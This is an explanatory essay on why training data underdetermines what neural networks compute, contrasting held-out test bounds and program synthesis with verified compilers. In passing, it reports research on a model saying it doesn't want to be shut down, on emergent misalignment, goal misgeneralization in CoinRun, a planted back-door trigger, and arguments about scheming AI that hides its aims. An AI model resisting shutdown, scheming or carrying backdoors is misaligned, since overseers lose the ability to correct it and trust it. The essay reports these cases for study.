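These results are striking because data usually do what developers expect. Betley and colleagues' model learned the task in its examples but also picked up unwanted behaviour, while the model trained on secure code behaved as expected. Companies routinely fix models' weaknesses by adding examples of the cases that went wrong, and they would have given up the practice if the results were mostly unpredictable. The damage can also be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model's good behaviour.

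When a program misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the lines responsible. The nearest equivalent for a network is to find the training examples responsible. The direct way is to remove an example, train again and compare the results, but this is impractical for billions of examples. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing an example.

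Influence functions estimate how the weights would change if a training example were removed. For example, a network might have one weight w, which is also its output, and three examples with targets 4, 6 and 8. The total squared error is lowest when w is the average, 6. The estimated change in w from removing the 8 is the slope of that example's loss at w = 6, divided by the curvature of the total loss. The slope is 2 × (6 − 8) = −4. The curvature is the rate at which the slope of the total loss changes, which is 2 for each example and so 6 in all. The estimate is therefore −4/6, or about −0.67. The actual change is −1, because the average of 4 and 6 is 5. The estimate is off because removing an example also changes the curvature, but this error becomes negligible with thousands of examples. For a large network, the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is so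 big that researchers have to approximate it.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the model's answer, not just its wording. For instance, when a model said that it didn't want to be shut down, the passages included science fiction about a computer in a similar position. But the influence was spread over many passages, so the answer couldn't be traced to a single line. An odd weakness of the estimates was that a passage's influence nearly vanished if two key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

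The estimates have become much better since then. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) follows the effect of each example through the whole training run instead of looking only at the final weights. Its predictions of the effect of leaving out some of the data very closely matched the results of actual retraining, while predictions from earlier methods often correlated only weakly with them. The method fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so its predictions apply to one particular run. Exact reproduction should help here, because anyone with Open-1B's published checkpoints could change an example, replay the steps that follow and see the true effect on the weights, at least over a short stretch of training.

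All these methods start from something a model has already done, much as a programmer starts from a bug report. Developers would also like to know what a dataset will do before they train on it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues made some progress on this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They recorded a model's internal activity during answers that showed a trait, such as flattery, and during answers that didn't, and took the difference as a direction that represents the trait. They then measured how much further each training example lay in that direction than the model's own answer to the same prompt. The average over a dataset predicted fairly well how strongly the trait would appear after training, and the measure caught some examples that a language model had read and judged harmless. But it requires running the examples through the model to be trained, so someone who has only the data can't use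 it.

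## What a low loss on sampled data guarantees

Developers usually can't tell from a dataset what a network trained on it will do, but they can measure how well the network performs. Most of what they know about a trained network comes from such measurements, starting with the loss.

### Two averages

Write f for the network, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) for the n training examples with their wanted outputs, and ℓ for the loss on one example. Training lowers the empirical loss, which is the average over these examples:

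L̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Developers would really like to lower the expected loss,

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Here D is the training distribution, from which the examples are assumed to be drawn, and E is the average over everything D could produce, weighted by how likely it is. Nobody can calculate this average for an interesting task, because nobody has a complete description of D, so researchers use the empirical loss as an estimate.

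If someone fixes a network before drawing n examples at random, its empirical loss differs from its expected loss only by chance, and the difference shrinks as n grows. But gradient descent picks the weights because they do well on these n examples, so their empirical loss is usually lower than their expected loss. An extreme case is the function that stores the larger digit for five test pairs and returns 0 for every other pair. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the function's empirical loss on the five pairs is 0, but its expected loss is 0.94 when all 100 pairs are equally likely.

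Large networks can memorize in the same way. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues took a standard image-recognition network that did well on new images and trained it again with random labels. It still reached almost zero error on the training images, even though the random labels held no information about other images. A network can therefore reach a low training loss whether it has learned the task or learned nothing useful.

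### Testing on fresh examples

The usual remedy is held-out testing, in which developers set some examples aside and run the finished network on them. Suppose the network gets a fraction r of the inputs from D wrong. The chance that it passes m independent fresh tests without an error is (1 − r)ᵐ. With 10,000 tests, a network that fails once in 1,000 inputs has about one chance in 22,000 of a clean result, but one that fails once in 10,000 has a 37% chance. A 95% bound comes from the largest r that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time:

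(1 − r)^10,000 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003.

*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) gives the upper bound on the error rate after a test without errors as 1 − exp(−ln(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of test inputs and δ is the accepted risk of a misleading test, here 0.05. Zero errors on 10,000 fresh inputs therefore supports an error rate below about 0.03%, which still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. One error in the test would raise the bound to about 0.05%, and ten would raise it to about 0.17%.

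This result holds for any distribution and any classifier. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) states it in this form and credits it to a 2005 tutorial by John Langford. The architecture, weights and training procedure make no difference, and the bound would hold equally well for a C function. The statistics are much older than neural networks, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses a version that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Control engineers also use the method. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (2026) applies it to how often a learned model of a system makes a large prediction error.

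The 95% describes the testing method. A network whose true error rate is above the bound will pass every test less than one time in 20. That depends on the examples being fresh. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks, each with a true error rate of 0.03% and with unrelated errors, and keeps any that passes all 10,000 tests. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The developer can restore the guarantee by dividing the 5% by 20, which doubles the bound to 0.06%.

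Establishing a smaller error rate takes proportionally more tests. A bound of one in a million takes about three million inputs without a failure. Lee Pike's standard for compilers, an error rate well under one in a billion, would take more than three billion.

### Valiant's theory of learning

A test bound applies to a network that already exists. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked when a good result can be guaranteed before a learning procedure starts. He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming, which fairly describes what gradient descent does.

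In Valiant's definition, a class of programs is learnable if a single algorithm works for every program in the class and every distribution of examples. Given a number h, the algorithm must have a probability of at least 1 − 1/h of finding a program that is wrong on at most 1/h of the distribution. Its running time may grow only polynomially with h and the size of the program. With h = 100, this means at least a 99% chance of finding a program that is at least 99% right. Valiant's main version also forbids false positives, so the learned program may fail to recognise an elephant but may never call something else an elephant. The definition allows for both an unlucky sample and a slightly wrong program. Researchers now usually give these two allowances separate symbols and call such a result "probably approximately correct".

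Valiant illustrates this with an urn of marbles, which here holds ten kinds in unknown proportions. Valiant's formula for the number of draws, 2h(ln h + 10), gives about 2,920 for h = 100. After that many draws, the chance is over 99% that the kinds still unseen make up less than 1% of the urn. As long as the unseen kinds make up at least 1%, every draw has at least a 1% chance of producing a new one, and 2,920 such draws are very unlikely to produce fewer than ten. This holds whatever the proportions are, but the person drawing the marbles learns nothing about what the unseen kinds look like.

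Valiant proved that three restricted classes of logical formula are learnable. He also argued that many functions that are easy to compute probably can't be learned, since an algorithm that could learn them all from examples could break good codes. His theorems don't cover gradient descent on a large network.

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to extend this kind of promise to networks. If training could have produced any of N functions, and the one it did produce fits all n training examples, then with 95% confidence its error rate is below

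(ln N + ln 20)/n.

The ln N term is there because the examples were used to choose the function. A network with nine weights of 32 bits each has at most 2²⁸⁸ settings, so with 10,000 training examples the bound is about 2%. The network for handwritten digits has 39,760 weights and 60,000 training images, so its bound is more than 1,400%, which is uninformative. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, but according to *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), several of them found a plain held-out test "surprisingly difficult to beat".

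### Inputs the bound leaves out

Both the expected loss and the test bound are relative to D. For example, the network trained only on the 55 pairs in which the first digit is at least as large as the second learned to return the first digit. Its empirical loss and its expected loss over the training distribution are both zero, so no amount of further data from that distribution would reveal an error. But if users enter all 100 pairs equally often, the network is wrong 45% of the time.

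Handwritten code can fail in the same way. The faulty optimization that subtracts b from a and checks the sign is right for all 100 pairs of single digits but wrong for about a quarter of all pairs of 32-bit integers.

Developers can still bound the error rate after a mild change of distribution. If no input becomes more than k times as common as it was, the error rate can grow at most k-fold, because each failing input contributes at most k times as much as before. With k = 10, the bound of 0.03% becomes 0.3%. If an input that never occurred in D now occurs, no finite k exists and the old test gives no bound.

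An adversary can cause a more extreme shift. If 300 inputs in a million fail and an attacker finds one of them, the attacker can send it every time. The input's rarity in ordinary use doesn't prevent this, and it makes the fault hard to find by testing. For example, a version of the larger-of-two function could have a back door that returns 0 whenever a is 1,234,567,890. A random 32-bit input triggers it about once in 4.3 billion tries, so 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it, but the person who put it there can trigger it at will. Adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that fool a network, can likewise be extremely rare under D but easy for an attacker to construct.

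Even without an attacker or a change in the inputs, the bound applies only to the average. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* describes the held-out estimate as "not example conditional at all", meaning that it doesn't adjust to the particular input. Suppose one call in 5,000 comes from a hidden number, and a trained call filter wrongly blocks every one of them. Its overall error rate is 0.02%, comfortably within the bound, even though people who hide their numbers can never get through. The filter also has a 14% chance of passing 10,000 tests without an error. A developer who thought of this group in advance could test it separately, but would need thousands of calls from hidden numbers.

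Valiant accepted most of this. He wanted teacher and learner to agree on nearly all "natural inputs", and wrote that their behaviour on unnatural ones is irrelevant. He even suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. This view is plausible for a concept such as "elephant", since people may have no settled opinion about a creature halfway between an elephant and a tapir. It fits poorly for a function that has a definite answer for every input, or for software to which strangers can send any input they like.

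### Beside the compiler's "every input"

In its simplest form, for programs that turn one input into one output, the claim for a verified compiler is:

For every source program S that cannot go wrong, and every input x, the binary's output on x is one that S allows.

The claim from the held-out test is:

With 95% confidence, the probability that f(x) is wrong, for x drawn from D, is below 0.03%.

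| | Verified compiler | Held-out test without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | The source program | The labels on the test examples |
| Inputs | Every input | A typical input from D |
| Failures allowed | None | Up to 0.03% of inputs, anywhere |
| Chance of being misled | None, if the proof's assumptions hold | Up to 5% |
| Artifacts covered | The binary of every program the compiler accepts | One network |
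| If the inputs change | Still holds | Needs a new test |

The compiler's claim covers every input. A low loss on sampled data supports a weaker claim, which leaves some probability that the test sample was misleading and some probability that the model is wrong on a new input. More data can make both probabilities arbitrarily small but not zero, so it can't guarantee correctness on every input unless there are few enough inputs to list. The task of picking the larger of two digits has only 100 possible input pairs, so testing all of them is as good as a proof.

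A test result applies to one set of weights, so any further training calls for another test, whereas CompCert's developers did their proof only once. Proofs about individual trained networks exist, but producing them is separate from training.

### A random search that ends in a proof

A search for a program can end in a guarantee as strong as a compiler's, so training's guarantee is not weaker simply because training searches for a program instead of translating one.

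*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a system that improves machine code by random changes. A superoptimizer looks for the best possible code for a short stretch of a program, while an ordinary compiler applies a fixed series of improvements. STOKE starts with a binary that LLVM produced without optimization. It repeatedly proposes a random edit, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one, and calculates a single penalty for wrong outputs and slowness. It always accepts an edit that lowers the penalty and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which helps it escape dead ends. At the paper's setting, an edit that raises the penalty by 10 has a 37% chance of being accepted.

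Ideally, the cost function would include a proof of correctness for every candidate, but the prover could check fewer than 100 candidates a second, far too few for a random search. STOKE could run nearly 500,000 tests a second, so it runs each candidate on a set of test inputs, 32 by default, and counts the output bits that differ from the original code's. This count works much like a loss. STOKE sends a candidate to a theorem prover only if it passes every test. The prover then looks for a starting state from which the candidate and the original code give different results. If it finds one, STOKE adds that state to the tests and continues the search.

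STOKE started with a 116-line multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found a version with 11 instructions. It ran 1.6 times as fast as the code GCC produced with full optimization, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten assembly. Nobody had designed this version, and it used a different method from the original, but the prover still established that the two were equivalent. STOKE handles only code without loops, and its prover makes some simplifying assumptions about memory and multiplication, but within those limits the proof covers every input.

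Schkufza and colleagues also give an example of how badly the tests alone could mislead, using the task of rounding a number up to the next power of two. In binary, a power of two has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so a program that always returns 0 differs from the right answer in only one bit per test. It gets a very low error score even though all its answers are wrong.

STOKE can finish with a proof because it has the original code, which determines the right answer for every input. Its random search can propose strange candidates safely because the prover rejects any it can't show to be equivalent to the original. Training usually has no original program for a prover to compare the network with.

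### Programming by example

Other systems search for ordinary, readable programs using only examples. The best known is Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013. A user with a column of names types the result they want for one or two rows, and Flash Fill looks for a short program that produces those results and applies it to the remaining rows.

In *Programming by Examples*, Gulwani and Jain (2019) give a program in a simplified version of Flash Fill's language that turns "evan chang" into "evanchang@cs.colorado.edu" by joining the first name, the last name and a fixed ending. But the language also allows fixed strings of any length, so a program that returns Evan Chang's address for every person on the list also fits the example. They write that "too many programs" match a small number of examples, and that asking users for many more would make the system tiresome to use.

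These systems therefore have to guess. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019) describes the usual solution, a ranking function that scores every program that fits and picks the one most likely to do what a user would expect on new data. Developers tune these rankings heavily. According to *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017), ranking helps a lot but is "not a complete solution". Other systems let the user choose. *ValiAssist* (2026), which describes a tool for giving feedback to programming students, mentions some that show previews or ask for confirmation.

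One advantage of programming by example over training is that it produces a short program that people can read and edit. Gulwani and Jain recommend it over machine learning for simple, well-defined tasks, where a script should be exactly right on every valid input, and recommend machine learning for complicated and fuzzy tasks. Readability may help less than expected, though. *Interactive Program Synthesis* reports that looking at the program didn't give users enough confidence in it, even if they could program.

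### Deep learning as a search for programs

Gradient descent is a little like STOKE in that it uses a graded score to search a huge space of candidates, but like Flash Fill, it learns only from examples. It uses far more examples than Flash Fill, and held-out tests can measure the learned function's errors. It also seems to favour some of the functions that fit the examples over others, as a ranking would, though nobody specified that preference explicitly.

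Some researchers think this hidden preference explains why deep learning works. In their view, training is a practical form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a requirement, and it favours simple programs built from reusable parts. The theoretical model is Solomonoff induction, an ideal but uncomputable way of learning that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

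The best evidence comes from looking inside networks. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. Such networks first memorize their training pairs and do badly on the others. Much later, when the training loss is already close to its minimum, they fairly suddenly get the other pairs right. By then the network has a general method: it places the numbers around a circle, adds their angles with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer whose angle fits best. In a network that recognizes photographs, Olah and colleagues traced how a detector for cars combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The view also makes sense of the experiment with random labels, because only the real labels have a short explanation.

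Its proponents admit that it has large gaps. Results as clean as the one on remainders are rare, and mostly come from small networks or unusually tidy parts of larger ones. Programs are discrete, whereas weights vary continuously, so if one network gradually turns into another, there may be no point at which its program changes. Nobody has a precise definition of a program that accounts for this, and nobody can fully explain how gradient descent, which only takes small steps downhill, would find simple programs in a space far too large to search. In the remainder network, a penalty on large weights favoured the general method, but it isn't clear how far that explanation extends.

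"Simple" is also hard to define. A one-line program can check whether an odd number of 20 particular switches in a row of 100 are on, yet gradient descent has great difficulty learning to do this from examples. Protein folding looks much more complicated, but networks have learned to predict folded structures very well. Program length alone evidently doesn't predict what a network will learn.

A scientific theory of deep learning may make training much better understood. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one is already emerging, and expect it to characterize important properties and statistics of training, the final weights and performance. But statistics of performance would still give less than a C programmer gets from the language definition, which determines a program's output for a given input.

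If the program-synthesis view is entirely right, we could reasonably expect networks to do well on many inputs unlike their training examples, since a real method for adding numbers works beyond the pairs that led to it. But the simplest program that fits the data may not be the one the developer wanted. "Return the first digit" is simpler than "return the larger digit", and it fits all 55 pairs in which the first digit is at least as large as the second. If the training data contained only those pairs, a preference for simplicity would pick the wrong program, and a better search would pick it more reliably.

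### Most software is only tested too

Few programmers prove anything about their code. They run it on some inputs, fix what goes wrong and release it. If people consider that good enough, it may seem unfair to criticize neural networks for relying on sampled data.

A developer who tests a network on 10,000 fresh random examples can bound its error rate in use. Programmers usually can't do this for ordinary programs, because they choose their test inputs by hand. Even the best figures for ordinary compilers are statistical. For example, the rates at which Yang and colleagues saw GCC and LLVM miscompile random programs are estimates for one distribution, the programs that Csmith generates.

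A programmer can read the source code as well as test it. Someone who has read the one-line function for the larger digit and tried it on 7 and 4, 3 and 8, and 5 and 5 has good reason to trust it on billions of untried pairs, because the function has only two cases and a back door at 1,234,567,890 would be visible as extra code. If a network passed the same three tests, that would be very weak evidence that it would get 6 and 9 right.

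This advantage shrinks as programs grow. The developers of a large operating system learn about many of its faults from crash reports. Tests and experience may be most of their evidence that the whole system works, though the source code still helps them find the cause of each fault.

### If the source program is wrong

A network with a tested error rate below 0.03% finds the larger digit more reliably than a faithfully compiled function with the mistyped `<`. The compiler's guarantee covers only the step from source to binary, but users care whether the result does what they wanted.

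When the labels are good, a held-out test can indicate how often a network gives the right answer, which is a real strength of trained systems. But if annotators regularly mistake one way of writing 7 for a 1, a network that makes the same mistake passes the test. The bound on its error rate then limits only how often it disagrees with the annotators.

The compiler's guarantee is also more useful than the objection implies, because whatever a programmer checks or corrects in the source carries over to the binary. Checking and correcting a dataset doesn't carry over to the trained network in this way. Even if a team checked all 55 of its labelled pairs and found them correct, the network trained on them would still wrongly return 3 when given 3 and 8.

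## Many different programs fit the same data

Many wrong functions besides "return the first digit" fit the 55 training pairs, in which the first digit is at least as large as the second. A function can give any of ten answers for each of the other 45 pairs, so 10⁴⁵ functions from pairs to digits fit the whole training set, and only one of them always returns the larger digit. Underdetermination means that many different functions fit the same training data equally well. Something other than the data has to determine which function the network computes.

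Suppose a small network has three neurons that compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b) and ReLU(b − a), and an output neuron that adds them with weights p, q and r. Training can change only these weights. In the training pairs, b is never larger than a, so the third neuron always gives 0. Training moves p and q to 1, which makes the output (a − b) + b = a, the right answer for every training pair. Since r has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. For a = 3 and b = 8, the trained network returns 8 + 5r, which is 8 if r started at 0, 3 if it started at −1, and 10.5 if it started at 0.5.

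Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A little weight decay would pull r towards 0 while p and q stayed close to 1, and the network would learn to return the larger digit. Researchers call the tendency of training to favour some functions over others inductive bias. Weight decay helps here only because of how the developer built the network. With just two neurons, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b − a), the training pairs again leave the second output weight free, but the network returns the larger digit if that weight is 1 and the first digit if it is 0. Weight decay would pull that weight towards 0, so the network would learn the wrong function.

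### Different binaries from one source

Compilers don't produce a unique result either. GCC and LLVM can turn the same C function into different instructions, and so can a single compiler at two optimization levels. A defender of the compiler analogy can fairly say that these differences don't matter, because all the binaries return 8 for 3 and 8. Many differences between networks are just as harmless. The network for handwritten digits has a layer of 50 neurons, and a developer could reorder them, along with their connections, in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways without changing what the network computes.

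If a dataset is a source program, however, it defines results only for the inputs it lists, and using any other input is like relying on undefined behaviour in C. A network that fits the 55 pairs is then a correct translation whatever it does with 3 and 8. Programmers try to avoid undefined behaviour, but people train networks mainly to use them on unlisted inputs. So it matters whether networks that fit the same data also agree on other inputs, and researchers can test this by training the same network many times.

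### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times on the same examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier added to the pretrained model.

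On 9,815 new examples from the same source, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, and all 100 got the same 526 examples wrong.

The runs' scores differed widely on a second test, whose sentences can mislead a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. On swaps like this the runs scored between 0% and 66.2%, with an average of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 4% to 76% on a related type, in which a sentence such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't imply "The doctors saw the manager". A developer could hardly have told the best of these models from the worst by their scores on the ordinary test.

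The runs agreed on much of the second test, sometimes because they all did badly. The best run got only 4% right on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers. The runs differed very widely on only one of the test's six main categories. Training evidently had a strong bias towards the word-overlap shortcut, and on some constructions it was a matter of chance whether a run avoided it.

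Some variation between runs is just noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so little of its variation came from the limited test set. A spread from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be this kind of noise.

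*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later grouped the 100 models by whether their weights lay in the same basin, a region with low loss. The groups almost exactly matched the division between models that used grammar and models that relied on shared words. Training therefore seems to have produced two different kinds of solution.

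### The same pattern in applied systems

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the problem in systems closer to practical use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the wrong behaviour scores best on the data. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model with the best possible score on those images would use the ink, so retraining on them wouldn't help. When a procedure is underspecified, a good model may be among those it can return, but nothing in the procedure favours it over the others.

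Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D,

so early case counts reveal only this difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. In the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 4.5%. The model's equations are exactly right in both cases, and a perfect fit to the early data still can't separate them. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

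They then trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 50 times with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. In ten copies of a system for detecting eye disease, performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

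The evidence was stronger in some tests than in others. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.2 points. A system for diagnosing skin conditions varied on one skin type by somewhat more than expected by chance, but D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues also extended the BERT experiment by repeating the pretraining, which McCoy and colleagues had kept fixed. They pretrained five models and fine-tuned each 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between a model's treatment of gendered pronouns and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on stereotypes much more than others. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for any behaviour that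 matters, since the ordinary test may not show that it is missing. This is good advice, but it only helps with behaviours the developer has thought of.

### The coin at the end of the level

Chance determined which solution each BERT run reached, but training can also produce the same unwanted solution every time. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

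The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since agents received it only for getting the coin, but "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level.

"Go to the wall" would have earned the reward too. To find out which of these the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases. But the system's critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that acts, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

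Other researchers got similar results. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A baseline agent did so in 55.50%, mostly because the coin is often in the way. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. The agent had learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese always was, and it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

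Another maze showed the inductive bias more clearly. An agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training data fit "find the yellow thing" and "find the line" equally well, and nobody had specified that colour mattered more than shape. The researchers discovered the preference by running the trained agent.

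### From memorizing to adding

Training can also move from a bad solution to a good one when the training loss no longer distinguishes them. The best-understood case is a network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using about 30% of the possible pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, with weight decay.

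In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized its training pairs. For the next 8,000 passes, the training loss stayed low and the test loss stayed high. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the test loss dropped. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the final method from the weights. Suppose the inputs are 100 and 50, so the sum is 150 and the remainder is 37. The network turns each number n into an angle, 2πkn/113, which it represents by a cosine and a sine. Here k is a whole number called the frequency, and w is short for 2πk/113. The network then combines the two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

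cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

A matching identity gives the sine. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 would score about 0.998, too close to 1 to distinguish it clearly from the right answer, 37. But the network adds the scores for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

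To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much higher. Removing nearly everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful.

They could then watch the method develop. During the quiet period, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the network's performance on its training pairs, so the network was coming to depend on them. It was switching from its memorized answers to the general method while the ordinary training loss hardly changed. The switch went in this direction because weight decay favors smaller weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than the memorized answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never switched.

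*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the network as a mixture of a memorizing part and a general part, and suggests that no other parts matter much for the loss. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the component that moves information between positions in a transformer, can add without these identities. If a network that uses the identities and one that doesn't both add every pair correctly, they are like two binaries compiled from the same source, which contain different instructions but produce the same results.

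Developers can also try to build in the bias they want. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes changes to the architecture that remove some of the network's freedom to memorize. One change makes the network combine the two numbers without regard to their order, which is safe because a + b equals b + a. Building in a bias this way requires the developer to know something about the answer already.

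### Why counting functions misleads

Some people argue that a network will probably learn a function its developers didn't want, because so many functions fit any training set. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument, which is that there are many more Xs than Ys and nothing strongly favours the Ys, so an X is much more likely. For the 55 pairs of digits, the argument would be that only one function in 10⁴⁵ is right, so training will almost certainly miss it.

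Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack an argument of this kind for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Counting works only if the possibilities are about equally likely. Similar reasoning would predict that networks hardly ever generalize. The addition network had almost 9,000 pairs left out of its training, with 113 possible answers each, so more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ functions fitted its training data. Training with weight decay still found the right one repeatedly. Chatbots can likewise follow instructions in languages that were largely missing from the examples used to teach them this skill.

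One good reply from defenders of counting arguments is that networks generalize well partly because researchers spent years finding techniques that make them do so. Success with those techniques doesn't show that networks would probably have generalized well without them. The addition network, for example, kept memorizing when training included no penalty on large weights. Nobody has yet found equally good techniques for giving an AI the right aims.

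The other reply is to weight each function by how likely training is to find it, and to argue that unwanted functions may still be more likely overall. This is the right way to set up the argument, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet "about 0.6" is a very safe guess. Someone who expects training to go wrong therefore needs evidence about which functions training favours.

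CoinRun provides evidence for both sides. The agent first learned something simple that its developers didn't want. But after training on levels where a few of the coins were placed randomly, it mostly learned the intended rule, even though countless odd rules would also have fitted those levels. It seems that a developer who covers the right cases can often expect a sensible result, and that the hard part is knowing which cases to cover. A C programmer has an easier job because the C standard specifies which behaviour it leaves open, while no document lists what a training procedure will favour.

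### Fifty pretraining runs

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that a powerful AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to come out differently if its makers trained it twice. Their critics point to signs that deep learning is fairly regular. In 2018, for example, Draxler and colleagues found that continuous paths of low loss connect the networks produced by separate training runs. The BERT models fit this view less well, but those experiments mostly repeated only the last stage of training.

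*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent test of pretraining. It adds 45 runs to five existing ones, making ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same English text and settings but differed in their random starting weights and in how the text was shuffled and divided into batches.

Most runs improved at about the same times, reached similar scores and represented grammatical information in similar ways. By a simple statistical rule, only two of the 50 were outliers, both of the largest model size. Their loss jumped during training, and they ended up with unusually low scores. This is good evidence that average ability doesn't depend much on luck, at least in small models.

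The individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, this means they give different answers to about 37.5% of them. Small models get many questions wrong, and their guesses may vary more easily than answers they have learned well, so the disagreement could be much smaller in a strong model. But the pattern resembles the BERT runs, in which models with similar averages behaved differently. The study also didn't include a test like the swapped sentences, where the BERT runs differed most.

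Van der Wal and colleagues could recognise the two bad runs from statistics of their weights, even with a method fitted to much smaller models. But a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which was too late to save much computing time.

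## Weights compiled from programs and weights trained from written descriptions

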